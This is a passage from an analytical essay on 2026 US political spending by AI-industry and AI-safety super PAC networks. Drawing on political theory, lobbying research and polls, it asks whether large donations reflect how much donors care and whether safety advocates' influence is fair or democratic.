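Greg Brockman's fortune is $25.5 billion, according to both Park's *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI* (2026) and Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026), a Chinese report on Forbes's list of the 400 richest Americans. The Huxiu report also puts six Anthropic co-founders at about $15.5 billion each. The table uses that figure for Dario Amodei, which is an assumption. For Anthropic, the table uses the company's valuation, which the Campaign Legal Center puts at close to $1 trillion.

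| Donor | Gift | Wealth or valuation | Share given | Same share of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented donor | $25 million | $2 billion | 1.25% | $625 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | $25.5 billion | 0.098% | $49 |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | $15.5 billion | 0.0065% | $3 |
| Anthropic | $40 million | $1 trillion | 0.004% | $2 |

By this measure, the Brockmans gave up about 15 times as much as Amodei, and neither gift was much of a sacrifice. The estimate of Brockman's wealth dates from a year after the gift, though, and most of that wealth is shares in a company that isn't publicly traded. If his fortune had been a tenth as large when he gave, the equivalent would be about $490. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each through a company of their firm, so their sacrifice depends on both how rich they are and how much of that money would otherwise have been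 theirs.

Some smaller gifts were probably better signals of how strongly the donors cared. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, gave $500,000 to the safety network's super PACs. Unless he has more than $510 million, that was a larger share of his wealth than the Brockmans gave of theirs. The same is true of the $999,900 from Peter Lofgren of Anthropic, unless he has more than about $1 billion. Yet the Brockmans' gift adds 50 times as much to a super PAC's budget as Cohen's.

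Wealth also makes it easier to bluff about how much one cares. In the earlier example of Hill's model, a cost of 0.56 was just enough to keep a mild voter from pretending to be intense, because the bluff would gain at most 0.56. If the action is a donation and the mild voter is ten times as rich as expected, giving the same amount of money costs that voter only about 0.056, so the bluff yields a net gain of about 0.5. Candidates can correct for this only by demanding ten times as much from someone ten times as rich, which requires knowing who is giving. Both networks include a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors. A candidate who knows only the total can't tell whether it came from one billionaire who cares little or from many people of modest means who care a lot.

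Political giving can also bring donors into conflict with their colleagues. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, cites internal messages and attributes Brockman's decision not to give Leading the Future a second $25 million to pressure from employees. The second gift would have cost Brockman another tenth of a percent of his fortune, so the expense is unlikely to have deterred him. Conflict with colleagues is harder for a rich person to ignore, and giving despite it would have been stronger evidence of how much he cared than the first gift was. His decision suggests a limit to what he would give up for the cause, although he may also have doubted that the spending was working.

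### Why a few large donors organize more easily

A group's budget also depends on how easily its members can act together. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few firms with large stakes tend to organize while millions of people with small stakes do not.

Suppose a $20 million campaign would raise the chance that Congress passes a certain law by 5 percentage points. A company that would gain $1 billion from the law can expect the campaign to bring it 5% of that, or $50 million, so it would pay the whole cost by itself.

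Suppose that defeating the law is worth $200 to each of 10 million people, or $2 billion in all. An equally effective campaign against it would be worth $100 million to them, or $10 each, and would cost only $2 each. But one person's $2 pays for only one ten-millionth of the campaign, so the expected benefit to that person is about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Each of them does better by keeping the $2 and hoping others pay. The company therefore gets its campaign and the 10 million people don't, although together they have twice as much at stake.

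Groups can sometimes overcome free riding by offering benefits that only members receive, which Olson called selective incentives. A union might give its members legal help. Most people who are mildly worried about AI belong to no such group, so their absence from donor lists is poor evidence that they don't care.

Leading the Future fits Olson's account closely, because two partners in one firm and one married couple supplied nearly all of its reported money. Anthropic also fits, because a single company could decide to give $40 million without persuading anyone else to contribute.

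Some of the other safety donors are harder to explain with Olson's theory. A lower risk of catastrophe would benefit everyone, including people who gave nothing, so a purely self-interested person would not have given $500,000, as Cohen did. Such donors presumably act from conviction, or to win the approval of people who share it, and their gifts are better evidence of concern than a company's. Anthropic's employees are a mixed case because many may have the same convictions but also stand to gain if the company does well.

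### Gifts that may pay for themselves

According to Huxiu, nearly all of Brockman's wealth comes from a stake of slightly under 3% in OpenAI. If a $25 million gift raised the expected value of his fortune by 0.1%, he would get his money back. This is the same figure as in the wealth calculation, because a gift that is small relative to a donor's fortune is both a small sacrifice and easy to recover. Amodei would need a rise of 0.0065%, on the same assumption about his wealth.

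Someone who cared only about money might have made the same gifts, so candidates can't infer much from them about how much the donors care. None of this shows that either man gave for profit.

One could reply that expecting a profit is a way of caring. A company with $1 billion at stake certainly minds which side wins, and the swimmers in the town with the threatened pool wanted it for their own use. I think this reply is partly right. Hill's model doesn't ask why voters want what they want, and even an investor's gift carries some information. If a donor believes that $25 million will raise the chance of a favorable law by 5 percentage points, and gives for that reason, the law must be worth at least

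$25 million ÷ 0.05 = $500 million

to the donor. But $500 million is about 2% of a fortune like Brockman's. Someone who fears losing a $50,000 job may have far more to lose in any sense that matters to a human life, and could never justify such a gift. Political budgets measure what is at stake in dollars, and rich people have more dollars at stake in almost everything.

Some evidence suggests that most political giving isn't an investment. Ansolabehere and de Figueiredo found that only about one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. Their own analysis found little relationship between contributions and votes after accounting for fixed differences between legislators and between constituencies. If contributions seldom buy anything, many donors probably give because they care, which would make donations better evidence of how strongly people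 feel. But the same research found that giving depends on income, so a large contribution partly reflects a large income. The votes studied also mostly followed contributions made under legal caps, so the findings may not apply to super PACs, which can do things for their donors that capped contributions can't.

### Votes that advertising adds

In Hill's account, candidates respond to a signal because they can learn from it about votes that already exist. A super PAC can also add votes by advertising, which changes the candidates' calculation.

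The earlier example had 100 voters, of whom 60 mildly favored policy A and 40 strongly favored policy B. With 100,000 voters in the same proportions, 6,000 would vote on the issue for A and 12,000 for B. Suppose donors now promise ads to any candidate who backs their policy, and each $200 of advertising adds one vote. The $200 is invented, and the true cost varies enormously between races. The candidate adds up, for each policy,

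votes gained = issue voters + (advertising money ÷ cost per vote).

| Money for A | Money for B | Votes from backing A | Votes from backing B | Candidate backs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6,000 | 12,000 | B |
| $1 million | None | 11,000 | 12,000 | B |
| $2 million | None | 16,000 | 12,000 | A |
| $2 million | $2 million | 16,000 | 22,000 | B |

In the third row, the money moves the candidate toward the majority's preference, but it can just as easily move a candidate away from it. In another earlier example, only 2 voters in 100 favored a policy, and they lost to 3 opponents who also voted on the issue. With 100,000 voters, they would lose by 1,000 votes, and more than $200,000 of advertising would reverse the result.

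The advertising term doesn't depend on how much anyone cares. A television station charges a billionaire the same for an ad as it charges a thousand volunteers who saved up for one, so the discount for wealth that Hill relies on disappears.

The added votes also come from people who may not care about AI. Both networks ran ads that appealed to voters' feelings about Trump instead. People who voted because of those ads may feel strongly about Trump, but they didn't ask for an AI policy and may dislike the one they get. Hill's argument that an intense minority's win can benefit society as a whole depends on intense voters gaining a lot. Here, only the donors and people who already agreed with them are sure to get the AI policy they wanted.

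Ads that argued about AI and changed people's minds would be easier to defend, because the votes they won would come from people with a view on the issue. In the South Carolina Senate race, Annie Andrews's attacks on "Data Center Darline" were closer to this kind of ad than much of what the AI super PACs paid for.

Askin takes Sullivan's view further and asks why, if trading money for influence is acceptable, the rich may not pay the poor to vote a certain way. The comparison is a little unfair to advertisers, because viewers can ignore an ad, and it may tell them something true and useful. But being able to ignore an ad does not make it evidence of how voters feel about AI.

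Donors can also fund campaigning in races where they can't vote. A person can vote in only one House district, while Leading the Future spent money in 50 federal races and Public First in 14. Hill's defense applies to candidates who side with intense voters because those voters can elect them, but a donor in California can't vote for or against Alex Bores in Manhattan, however much the donor cares.

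Askin and Sullivan disagree about nearly everything else, but both oppose special limits on gifts from outside a district. They have a good reason, since a representative from Manhattan votes on laws that also bind Californians. But letting outsiders speak and spend doesn't make them constituents, and a candidate who yields to them is not responding to how strongly the district's own voters care.

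### Should people with more at stake have more say?

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defended unequal influence without relying on signals. They argued that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. On this view, the swimmers would deserve more say about the pool than neighbors who never use it, because closing it would affect the swimmers more. Stakes differ from intensity because people can have a lot at stake without knowing it, and can care passionately about decisions that hardly affect them.

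Firms seem to do well by this test. The Campaign Legal Center reports that the American AI market had about $41 billion in revenue in 2025 and, by some measures, has already passed $100 billion in 2026. But a company has no welfare of its own, so its stake has to come from the people who own it, work for it or use its products. An investor who loses half of a $2 billion fortune still has $1 billion. Investors may deserve somewhat more say than people a law doesn't affect, but hardly thousands of times more.

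Workers may have larger stakes than investors. Someone whose job disappears can lose a home, and the Campaign Legal Center lists widespread job loss among the risks that AI policy has to address. Workers don't all have the same interests, since strict rules might protect an office worker's job but eliminate a data center electrician's. If influence were proportional to stakes, both workers would have a stronger claim to it than most of the donors to either network.

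Catastrophic risk is very different because its stakes, though large in total, are spread almost evenly. If a safety law lowered each American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million, it would prevent 340 deaths on average across about 340 million people. If it lowered the chance by one in 10,000, it would prevent 34,000. A safety advocate who has worked on the problem for ten years would be no more likely to die in such a catastrophe than a neighbor who has never thought about it.

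The proportional view therefore gives the public's safety a lot of weight. Advocates can argue on behalf of everyone who is exposed, but their own exposure doesn't entitle them to more say than their neighbors. The view would also give some say to people in other countries, who would face the same catastrophe but have no vote in American elections.

Giving people political influence according to what they have at stake would be very hard. Their stakes depend on how large the risk is and how much a patchwork of state laws would cost, and the two networks disagree about both. Anyone allocating influence this way would first have to settle much of the policy dispute.

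McMurray (2025), in *The Invisible Hand of Politics*, describes conditions in which nobody would need to measure stakes. He models politics as a tug of war in which each citizen pulls policy toward a preferred position and bears a personal burden that rises with effort. When influence is equally burdensome for everyone, people pull harder the further policy is from what they want. Policy then settles at the average of everyone's preferred positions, where total satisfaction with policy is highest.

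Imagine ten citizens and a policy scale from 0 to 10. Nine want 0 and one wants 10. Policy settles at 1, where nine people each pull with a force of 1 in one direction and one person pulls with a force of 9 in the other. Now let the tenth citizen be rich enough to exert 100 times as much force at the same personal cost. The balance becomes

9 × x = 100 × (10 − x),

so policy settles at about 9.2. One person gets nearly everything, with exactly the same preferences as before. McMurray concludes that worries about the unfair influence of the wealthy are justified when influence comes more cheaply to some people than to others.

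Adding a rich opponent helps only partly. If an eleventh citizen wants 0 and is as powerful as the tenth, policy settles at about 4.8, close to the midpoint between the two rich citizens, and the other nine still have little influence. Similarly, evenly matched AI networks would not ensure that policy reflects what everyone else wants. The model may overstate the other nine's influence, because it assumes that one person's effort moves policy as far in a large country as in a small one, which leaves out Olson's reason for not taking part.

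Much of the effort in McMurray's model is also wasted, because citizens pulling in opposite directions cancel each other out. They would all be better off if they agreed to stop, but none could trust the others to keep the agreement. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, supporters and opponents of Bores spent about $27 million, and the nomination went to another candidate who supported the RAISE Act.

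## Does industry spending weaken the objection to safety advocates?

If spending is a poor measure of how much people care, neither AI network can use its budget to justify extra influence. The industry's spending may still affect the objection to safety advocates, because it changes the political conditions they work in. The advocates' defenders can argue that critics must hold both sides to the same standard, that the advocates offset the industry's influence, or that the fight has drawn in more of the public.

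### The same standard for both sides

The equal-standards argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If it is unfair for a small group to have more influence over AI policy than its numbers justify, it is unfair whichever group it is.
2. The industry's donors are a small group with that kind of influence.
3. So anyone who faults safety advocates for it must fault the industry's donors too.

The ideal of an equal say applies to everyone, so the first premise is hard to reject. The second is well supported, since four people gave nearly all of the money that the industry network's super PACs reported. The Campaign Legal Center already argues this way, criticizing the donors on both sides. It wants to overturn the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend without limit on elections, which would restrict both networks.

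A critic of the safety advocates could argue that the two groups differ because the advocates want the government to restrain other people, which needs more justification, while the industry mostly wants to be left alone. But the industry network also wants Congress to stop states from making rules their own voters may want. And the argument is about which policy is better, so it doesn't explain why four investors and executives should have more say than other citizens.

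The best reply to the equal-standards argument is that showing a critic to be selective doesn't defend the advocates. Suppose a resident complains about the swimmers' private meetings with councillors but ignores the developer's leaflets. The resident is inconsistent, but the swimmers still had meetings that other people couldn't get. The resident could become consistent by criticizing both groups or neither, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either option.

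The argument does rule out using the objection to favor the industry over safety advocates. A lawmaker who ignored the advocates because they were few and intense, and then took the industry's advice, would not have made AI policy any more democratic.

Industry spending also forces critics of safety advocates to specify what they find unfair. If they object to influence that comes from wealth, their complaint applies to large donors on both sides but hardly to a volunteer who calls legislators in the evenings. If they object to any group having influence out of proportion to its size, their complaint covers the volunteer, but also unions, churches and parents' groups. Safety advocates face the same choice when they complain about the industry's money, because groups on their own side outspent the industry in the fight over Alex Bores.

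Industry spending is relevant only to the fairness version of the objection. It doesn't affect the mandate version, because the industry's lack of a mandate doesn't give safety advocates one.

### Madison and the hope that factions check each other

A more ambitious defense is that the advocates make policy more representative by resisting the industry. The idea that rival groups can restrain one another is often traced to James Madison. In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), he defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a common passion or interest against the rights of others or the good of the whole community. He thought a free government could control the effects of faction but not remove its causes. He expected a large republic to contain so many interests that a single one could not easily dominate.

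Madison was less worried about a minority faction than a majority one, because he expected the majority to defeat a minority "by regular vote." That remedy works only when the majority votes based on the issue. If most people choose candidates for other reasons, a minority faction can prevail more easily than Madison expected, and its main obstacle may be an opposing minority.

The counterweight argument applies this to AI:

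1. The industry's spending pushes AI policy away from what most people want.
2. Safety advocates push it in the opposite direction.
3. They don't push so hard that policy ends up even further from the majority on the other side.
4. So policy is closer to what most people want than it would be without the advocates.

If its premises are true, this argument directly answers the distortion version of the objection, because removing the advocates would increase the distortion.

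### When a second push helps

Imagine a scale of AI rules from 0, meaning none, to 10, the strictest anyone proposes. If neither group did anything, policy would settle at 6. The industry pushes it down by 3 points, so with the industry alone it settles at 3. In general,

policy = 6 − industry's push + advocates' push.

| Majority wants | Advocates' push | Policy with both groups | Distance from majority with industry alone | Distance with both groups |
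|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

When the majority wants 6, a push of 2 or 3 by the advocates helps, but a push of 7 leaves policy further from the majority than the industry did. When the majority wants 2, the industry alone already leaves the rules slightly too strict, and anything the advocates do makes matters worse. The advocates bring policy closer to the majority only if

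0 < advocates' push < 2 × (majority's position − policy with industry alone).

The argument therefore depends on two facts about the world: where the majority stands and how strong the two pushes are.

On the first, polls favor the advocates, at least in general terms. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 68% of the 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 22% thought it had done about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

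The majority probably wants stricter rules than the present ones, but these answers don't show how much stricter, and the majority could still prefer less regulation than the safety network does. Someone who wants more regulation may be thinking of children's safety, on which both AI networks favor some protections. The polls also don't cover whether Congress or the states should write the rules, which is the main dispute between the networks.

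The relative strength of the two sides is also uncertain, but the safety side is unlikely to be twice as strong as the industry. They spent similar amounts on federal races, and the industry was probably stronger overall if we add the large AI companies' lobbying and the president's support for preemption. Spending is a poor measure of strength, however, because much of the money went to a single House primary.

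### What research on lobbying has found

The counterweight argument also assumes that opposition reduces what an industry's money can achieve. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues provide some of the best evidence in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues, chosen at random from those on which groups lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2002. They treated everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, added up each side's resources and followed the issues for about four years.

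The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. These results could mean that money hardly matters, or that it matters but the two sides usually have similar amounts of it.

Baumgartner and colleagues found a good deal of support for the second explanation. Where one side had plentiful resources, the other usually did too, partly because a strong campaign prompts opponents to organize. They call this counter-mobilization. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance:

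| Side with the large advantage | Issues | Times it got what it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders of existing policy | 7 | 6 |
| Supporters of change | 12 | 5 |

Existing policy survived on about six in ten of all issues, so defenders with a large advantage did better than usual, while supporters of change with one did about as well as usual. These groups of seven and 12 issues are too small to establish this, but a statistical analysis of the full sample found a similar pattern. Defenders' chance of success over two years rose from 76% when they were fairly poor relative to their opponents to 94% when they were fairly rich. For supporters of change, it rose from 17% to 32%.

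The industry is defending existing policy when a state considers its first AI safety law, but it is seeking change when it asks Congress to preempt state laws. If the safety network disappeared, the industry would probably win more state fights. It would still struggle to get preemption through Congress, where any major bill is hard to pass.

Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, some of whom worked on the same study, concluded that business can be effective when nobody opposes it or when its opponents can't contest every issue. But even unopposed lobbying sometimes fails. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated back to the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported the campaign, no organized group opposed it, and only two members of the House voted against the bill. But the Senate had other priorities,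 the session ended, and by the next one the budget surplus was gone.

The study predates super PACs and covers lobbying, so it can't show how $8 million of attack ads affects a lawmaker. It also measured success by whether a side changed existing policy or defended it. Existing policy may already favor whoever won earlier fights, so an old imbalance could remain even if both sides have been equally successful since 1999.

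### Opposition can provoke more opposition

Groups often lobby legislators who already agree with them, which looks wasteful. *Counteractive Lobbying* (Austen-Smith and Wright, 1994) proposes that a group does this mainly when the other side is trying to win those legislators over. The paper found evidence for this in the lobbying of senators over Robert Bork's 1987 nomination to the Supreme Court. Public First Action's promise to stand by politicians who back AI safeguards follows the same logic.

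*The Dynamics of Interest Representation at the U.S. Supreme Court* reports mixed results from other research on whether groups respond to their opponents. Surveys it cites suggest that groups are more likely to lobby where their opponents are active, and another study it cites found that companies are more politically active when unions are.

If the industry responds this way, the counterweight argument is somewhat weaker. Suppose each point of pressure from the advocates provokes an extra half point from the industry. Two points of pressure would then move policy only from 3 to 4. If each point provoked more than one point in return, the advocates would move policy further from what the majority wants.

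Adam Kovacevich goes further and traces Leading the Future to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. If he is right, policy might have stayed at 6 without the advocates, and their later efforts could at best repair damage their own side had provoked. This can't be the full explanation, because the push in Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws came before either network existed. But the industry may have built a larger fund because of its opponents.

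### What the counterweight leaves out

Two opposed groups can offset each other only on the questions where they disagree. Public First's main demands concern powerful models, children and chip exports. If most people's biggest complaint is about something else, such as electricity bills, a perfect balance between the two networks would not help them. They might even be worse off, because the networks compete for lawmakers' limited time.

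The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that, in lobbying in general, the total resources of opposing sides may balance while a few interests at the top keep getting what they want, and that more spending by more groups does not displace them. In AI policy, much of the publicly known money on the safety side comes from Anthropic and its staff, so spending to counter the industry partly adds another powerful interest at the top.

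The industry can also use the counterweight argument, as Leading the Future did at its launch. If states were about to pass laws much stricter than most people wanted, the network would be right to say that it was bringing policy back toward the majority. Neither side gains a better claim by organizing second. The argument depends on which side is moving policy away from what the public wants, and that could change from one bill to the next.

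The argument also doesn't answer the fairness version of the objection. When two small groups cancel each other out, each still has far more influence than an ordinary citizen. A resident who resents the swimmers' private meetings won't feel better after learning that the developer had some too.

### Bringing in the audience

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought the most important fact about a conflict was how many bystanders joined it. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he argued that the side winning a private fight wants to keep it private, while the losing side has reason to bring in other people. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in several countries, Pepper Culpepper similarly argued that business usually gets its way when voters pay little attention, because politicians then rely on its lobbying and expertise. When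 voters do pay attention, politicians have more reason to follow them.

This suggests a third defense of the safety advocates:

1. Companies have most influence over issues that few voters follow.
2. The industry's spending, and the public fight over it, made more voters follow AI.
3. Voters who follow the issue mostly want stronger rules.
4. So any stronger rules that result reflect the public's wishes, and the advocates' intensity no longer explains them.

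This defense fits Kendall and Carey's view of politics as a contest before an uninvolved jury, and it could answer more of the objection than the other two defenses. If voters made the decision, policy would not differ from what they wanted. Voters could also supply the mandate that the advocates lack, but only on a question they had actually decided. The 2026 elections can test each step of this argument.

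### How much did AI matter to voters?

AI hardly mattered in voters' choice between candidates. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI came last in its post-election survey, with 1% of voters saying it drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's October poll (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

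Suppose that 1% of 100,000 voters choose a candidate because of AI, and that their views on regulation match the public's. Of those 1,000 people, 680 want more regulation than there is now and 80 want less. The candidate who favors more regulation gains a net 600 votes, or 0.6% of the total. That could decide a very close race, but most candidates could safely ignore it.

The results were much clearer when people voted on data centers directly. On November 3, ten states had a total of 41 local measures on data centers, and opponents of development won 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). There, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and Piqua, Urbana and three other communities banned all data centers. Illinois had seven measures, some of which were only advisory.

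The two results are consistent because people vote on a ballot measure separately from issues like the economy. Someone who cares only slightly about data centers still has to vote yes or no, and that vote counts as much as anyone else's. In an election for Congress, the same person's opinion on data centers has little effect on their vote because they care more about prices and war. A referendum therefore gives a majority with mild opinions power that it doesn't have when it elects representatives.

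A few candidates did campaign on data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won. In a Republican primary in Utah, Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over his position on a large data center project. Moore had not directly opposed the project, and Axios reports that he won.

The margin of victory in the ballot measures should not be surprising, since national polls had already found lopsided opposition. The share opposed depends on the question. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* put it at 71% in March 2026, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes an October CNBC report that put it at 63%.

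| Poll | When | Oppose a data center nearby | Support one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | 27% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% |
| CNBC, in Political Wire | Published October 2026 | 63% | 13% |

Annenberg lets people answer that they neither support nor oppose a data center, and a quarter did so in the summer. Gallup reports almost everyone as for or against, which probably explains most of the gap between the two polls in March. Among those who took a side in Annenberg's summer survey, 81% were opposed (61 ÷ (61 + 14)). With opinion that one-sided, opponents would expect to win most local votes. The places that voted were also not typical, since a town without a dispute over a data center has little reason to vote on one.

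### Did the spending cause the backlash?

Axios writes that spending by the industry's groups made AI a more visible issue for voters. The attack on Bores in particular drew national attention. News reports about billionaires paying for elections could also have given people who already disliked data centers another reason to distrust the companies behind them.

The timing of the polls suggests that the networks' spending did not drive the change in public opinion. Annenberg's two surveys span the months in which the networks spent heavily on primaries. Over that period, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, but the share of people who wanted more regulation did not change, and neither did expectations of AI's effect on the country. If the fight between the networks had been changing minds, we would expect opinions to shift first on regulation, which is what they were fighting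 over.

The spending might have made people care more about an opinion they already held, and the Annenberg surveys would miss that. But Cygnal's result shows that the spending can't have made AI the main issue for many people. It may have done more to make AI a secondary concern.

Many of the ads never mentioned AI, so they were also badly suited to drawing people into an argument about it. Most of the money went to federal primaries, while the ballot measures were local. Building the Future's ads for candidates who favor data centers began less than three weeks before the vote.

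Local causes explain the ballot results more simply. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure as voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organizers had opposed data centers for years. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an organizer in Texas who said rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers. The state's tax break for data centers is on course to cost about $3.3 billion.

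The share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects also rose, from 41% to 53% in a year, according to an AP-NORC poll (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek panel that AI executives had added to people's anxiety with their own warnings about job losses and other risks.

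One poll suggests that the AI industry's spending could hurt the candidates it supports if opponents publicized it, but doesn't show that it already has. Guardrails Action, an advocacy group tied to a super PAC on the safety side, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had taken a donation from an AI super PAC, according to *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026). However, super PACs can't legally donate to candidates. Respondents were also told about the money, whereas most voters who saw the networks' ads probably didn't know who had paid for them.

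The spending therefore looks like a minor cause of the backlash at most. A researcher could test this by comparing how opinion changed in districts where the networks advertised heavily and in similar districts where they didn't. The New York primary would be the best place to look, but the safety side spent the most there, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of both sides' campaigns rather than the effect of the industry's alone.

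### Do data centers tell us anything about catastrophic risk?

When Gallup asked opponents of local data centers for their reasons, half mentioned resource use, mainly water and energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five cited the quality of local life, and a similar share cited economic costs such as higher utility bills. Concerns about AI itself made up most of the remaining reasons. Few people seem to oppose a data center because they fear that the models it runs could cause a disaster.

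Many people who like AI also oppose data centers nearby. In Annenberg's survey, only 29% of frequent AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But 60% of frequent users opposed a local data center, close to the 64% of nonusers who did. In the CNBC report, Trump supporters who identify with his MAGA movement were similarly split. About 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and about 27% wanted a pause. Yet more of them opposed a data center within 10 miles of home than supported one.

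The votes against data centers are therefore poor evidence of support for the safety advocates' agenda. A ban in Piqua may just move a data center to another town, and it does not require any developer to test its models. If enough places refused data centers, a shortage of computing power could slow the development of advanced AI. Some safety advocates might welcome that, but the towns were not asked to decide whether to slow AI development.

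Polls about AI in general are better evidence, because their questions are about the technology itself. In September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But "risks" can mean scams and lost jobs as well as catastrophe, and people in Annenberg's survey viewed the effects on privacy, children's safety online and employment most negatively.

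People can want the same law for different reasons. A parent who worries about chatbots and a researcher who worries about biological weapons could both support independent audits of AI companies. If most people want such audits, a law requiring them does not distort policy, whoever campaigned for it. But the advocates could not claim that the public had endorsed their view of catastrophic risk.

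Schattschneider would have expected this difficulty, because he thought that people who join a fight often change what it is about, and that whoever defines the issue has great power over the result. In 2026 a large audience joined a fight over AI and made it about land, water and electricity. Where that audience voted directly, the result was close to a mandate, because a ballot measure covers one issue and so avoids Dahl's problem of inferring support for a policy from a vote for a candidate. But the mandate was for 40 communities to restrict data centers, and no ballot included the question of what AI developers should have to do about catastrophic risk.

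## Does industry spending strengthen the objection?

The industry's spending also gives critics of safety advocates a possible argument. Many people who learn that four donors gave $75 million to elect friendly politicians feel that something has gone wrong. Sledge reports that Public Citizen calls super PACs built on this model "corporate supremacist." A critic can ask exactly what has gone wrong and whether safety advocates are doing the same thing.

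### From the industry's case to a general rule

The critic's argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The industry's donors influence AI policy because they care intensely about it, not because many voters agree with them.
2. That influence is unfair.
3. So influence that comes from intensity instead of numbers is unfair.
4. Safety advocates have influence of this kind.
5. So their influence is unfair too.

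If this is right, anyone who condemns Leading the Future has to accept a rule that also condemns unpaid safety activists.

The first premise is doubtful, because a billionaire's gift is poor evidence of how much the donor cares. If the donors' influence comes mainly from their wealth, their example cannot show what is wrong with intensity.

Even if the first two premises are true, the general rule doesn't follow from them, because the industry's donors differ from other citizens in several ways. They are very rich, and many could profit from the policies they support. Comparing cases that differ in only one of these features helps show which feature makes the influence seem unfair.

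| Invented case | Cares intensely? | Uses great wealth? | Stands to profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI investor gives $25 million to elect opponents of regulation | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| A retired billionaire with no AI shares gives $25 million for fear of a catastrophe | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Union members knock on doors to protect their jobs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Volunteers call legislators about AI safety every evening | Yes | No | No |

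The volunteers care a great deal and the union members hope to gain, but few people would call either group's influence unfair. The retired billionaire is a harder case, but the complaint that one person should not have so much power over elections applies whether or not that person expects a profit. Wealth is therefore the most likely source of the unfairness, and a rule against using it to influence elections would not restrict unpaid activists.

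Anyone who thinks private gain also matters would have to apply that rule to Anthropic. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, argues that the company calls for regulation but prefers certain kinds. It opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version of SB 1047 before the veto. A company can prefer a weaker bill because it is cheaper to comply with or better written. Either reason could also explain Leading the Future's support for the final version of the RAISE Act.

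The critic could reply that spare time is unequally distributed too. *The Rise of Activation Strategies* (2000), by the political scientist Steven Schier, reviews research showing that Americans who attend meetings, write to legislators or work on campaigns tend to be richer and better educated than those who don't. In one study of different kinds of political activity, voters resembled the public as a whole most closely and campaign donors least.

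Volunteering also favors some people over others, but much less than giving does. Someone who volunteers 40 hours a week gives 40 times as much time as a neighbor who can spare one hour, while a $25 million gift is 500,000 times as large as a $50 one. The general rule is persuasive against large donors on both sides, but a critic who wants to apply it to volunteers needs a reason that the industry's case doesn't provide.

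### How the safety side copied the industry

Another argument is that the industry's spending changed the safety advocates themselves:

1. The objection has little force against people who influence policy only by research, argument and volunteering.
2. It has more force against a group whose influence depends on a few large donors.
3. To oppose the industry, safety advocates built a network that depends on large donors, including an AI company.
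4. So the industry's spending has strengthened the objection to safety advocates.

The third premise is largely true. Public First's founders chose a structure much like their rival's, and Anthropic is by far the network's largest publicly named donor, although it barred the network from spending its gifts on elections.

The conclusion is too broad because "safety advocates" covers several groups of people whose influence has different sources.

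| Group | Main source of influence | Does the charge of imitation apply? |
|---|---|---|
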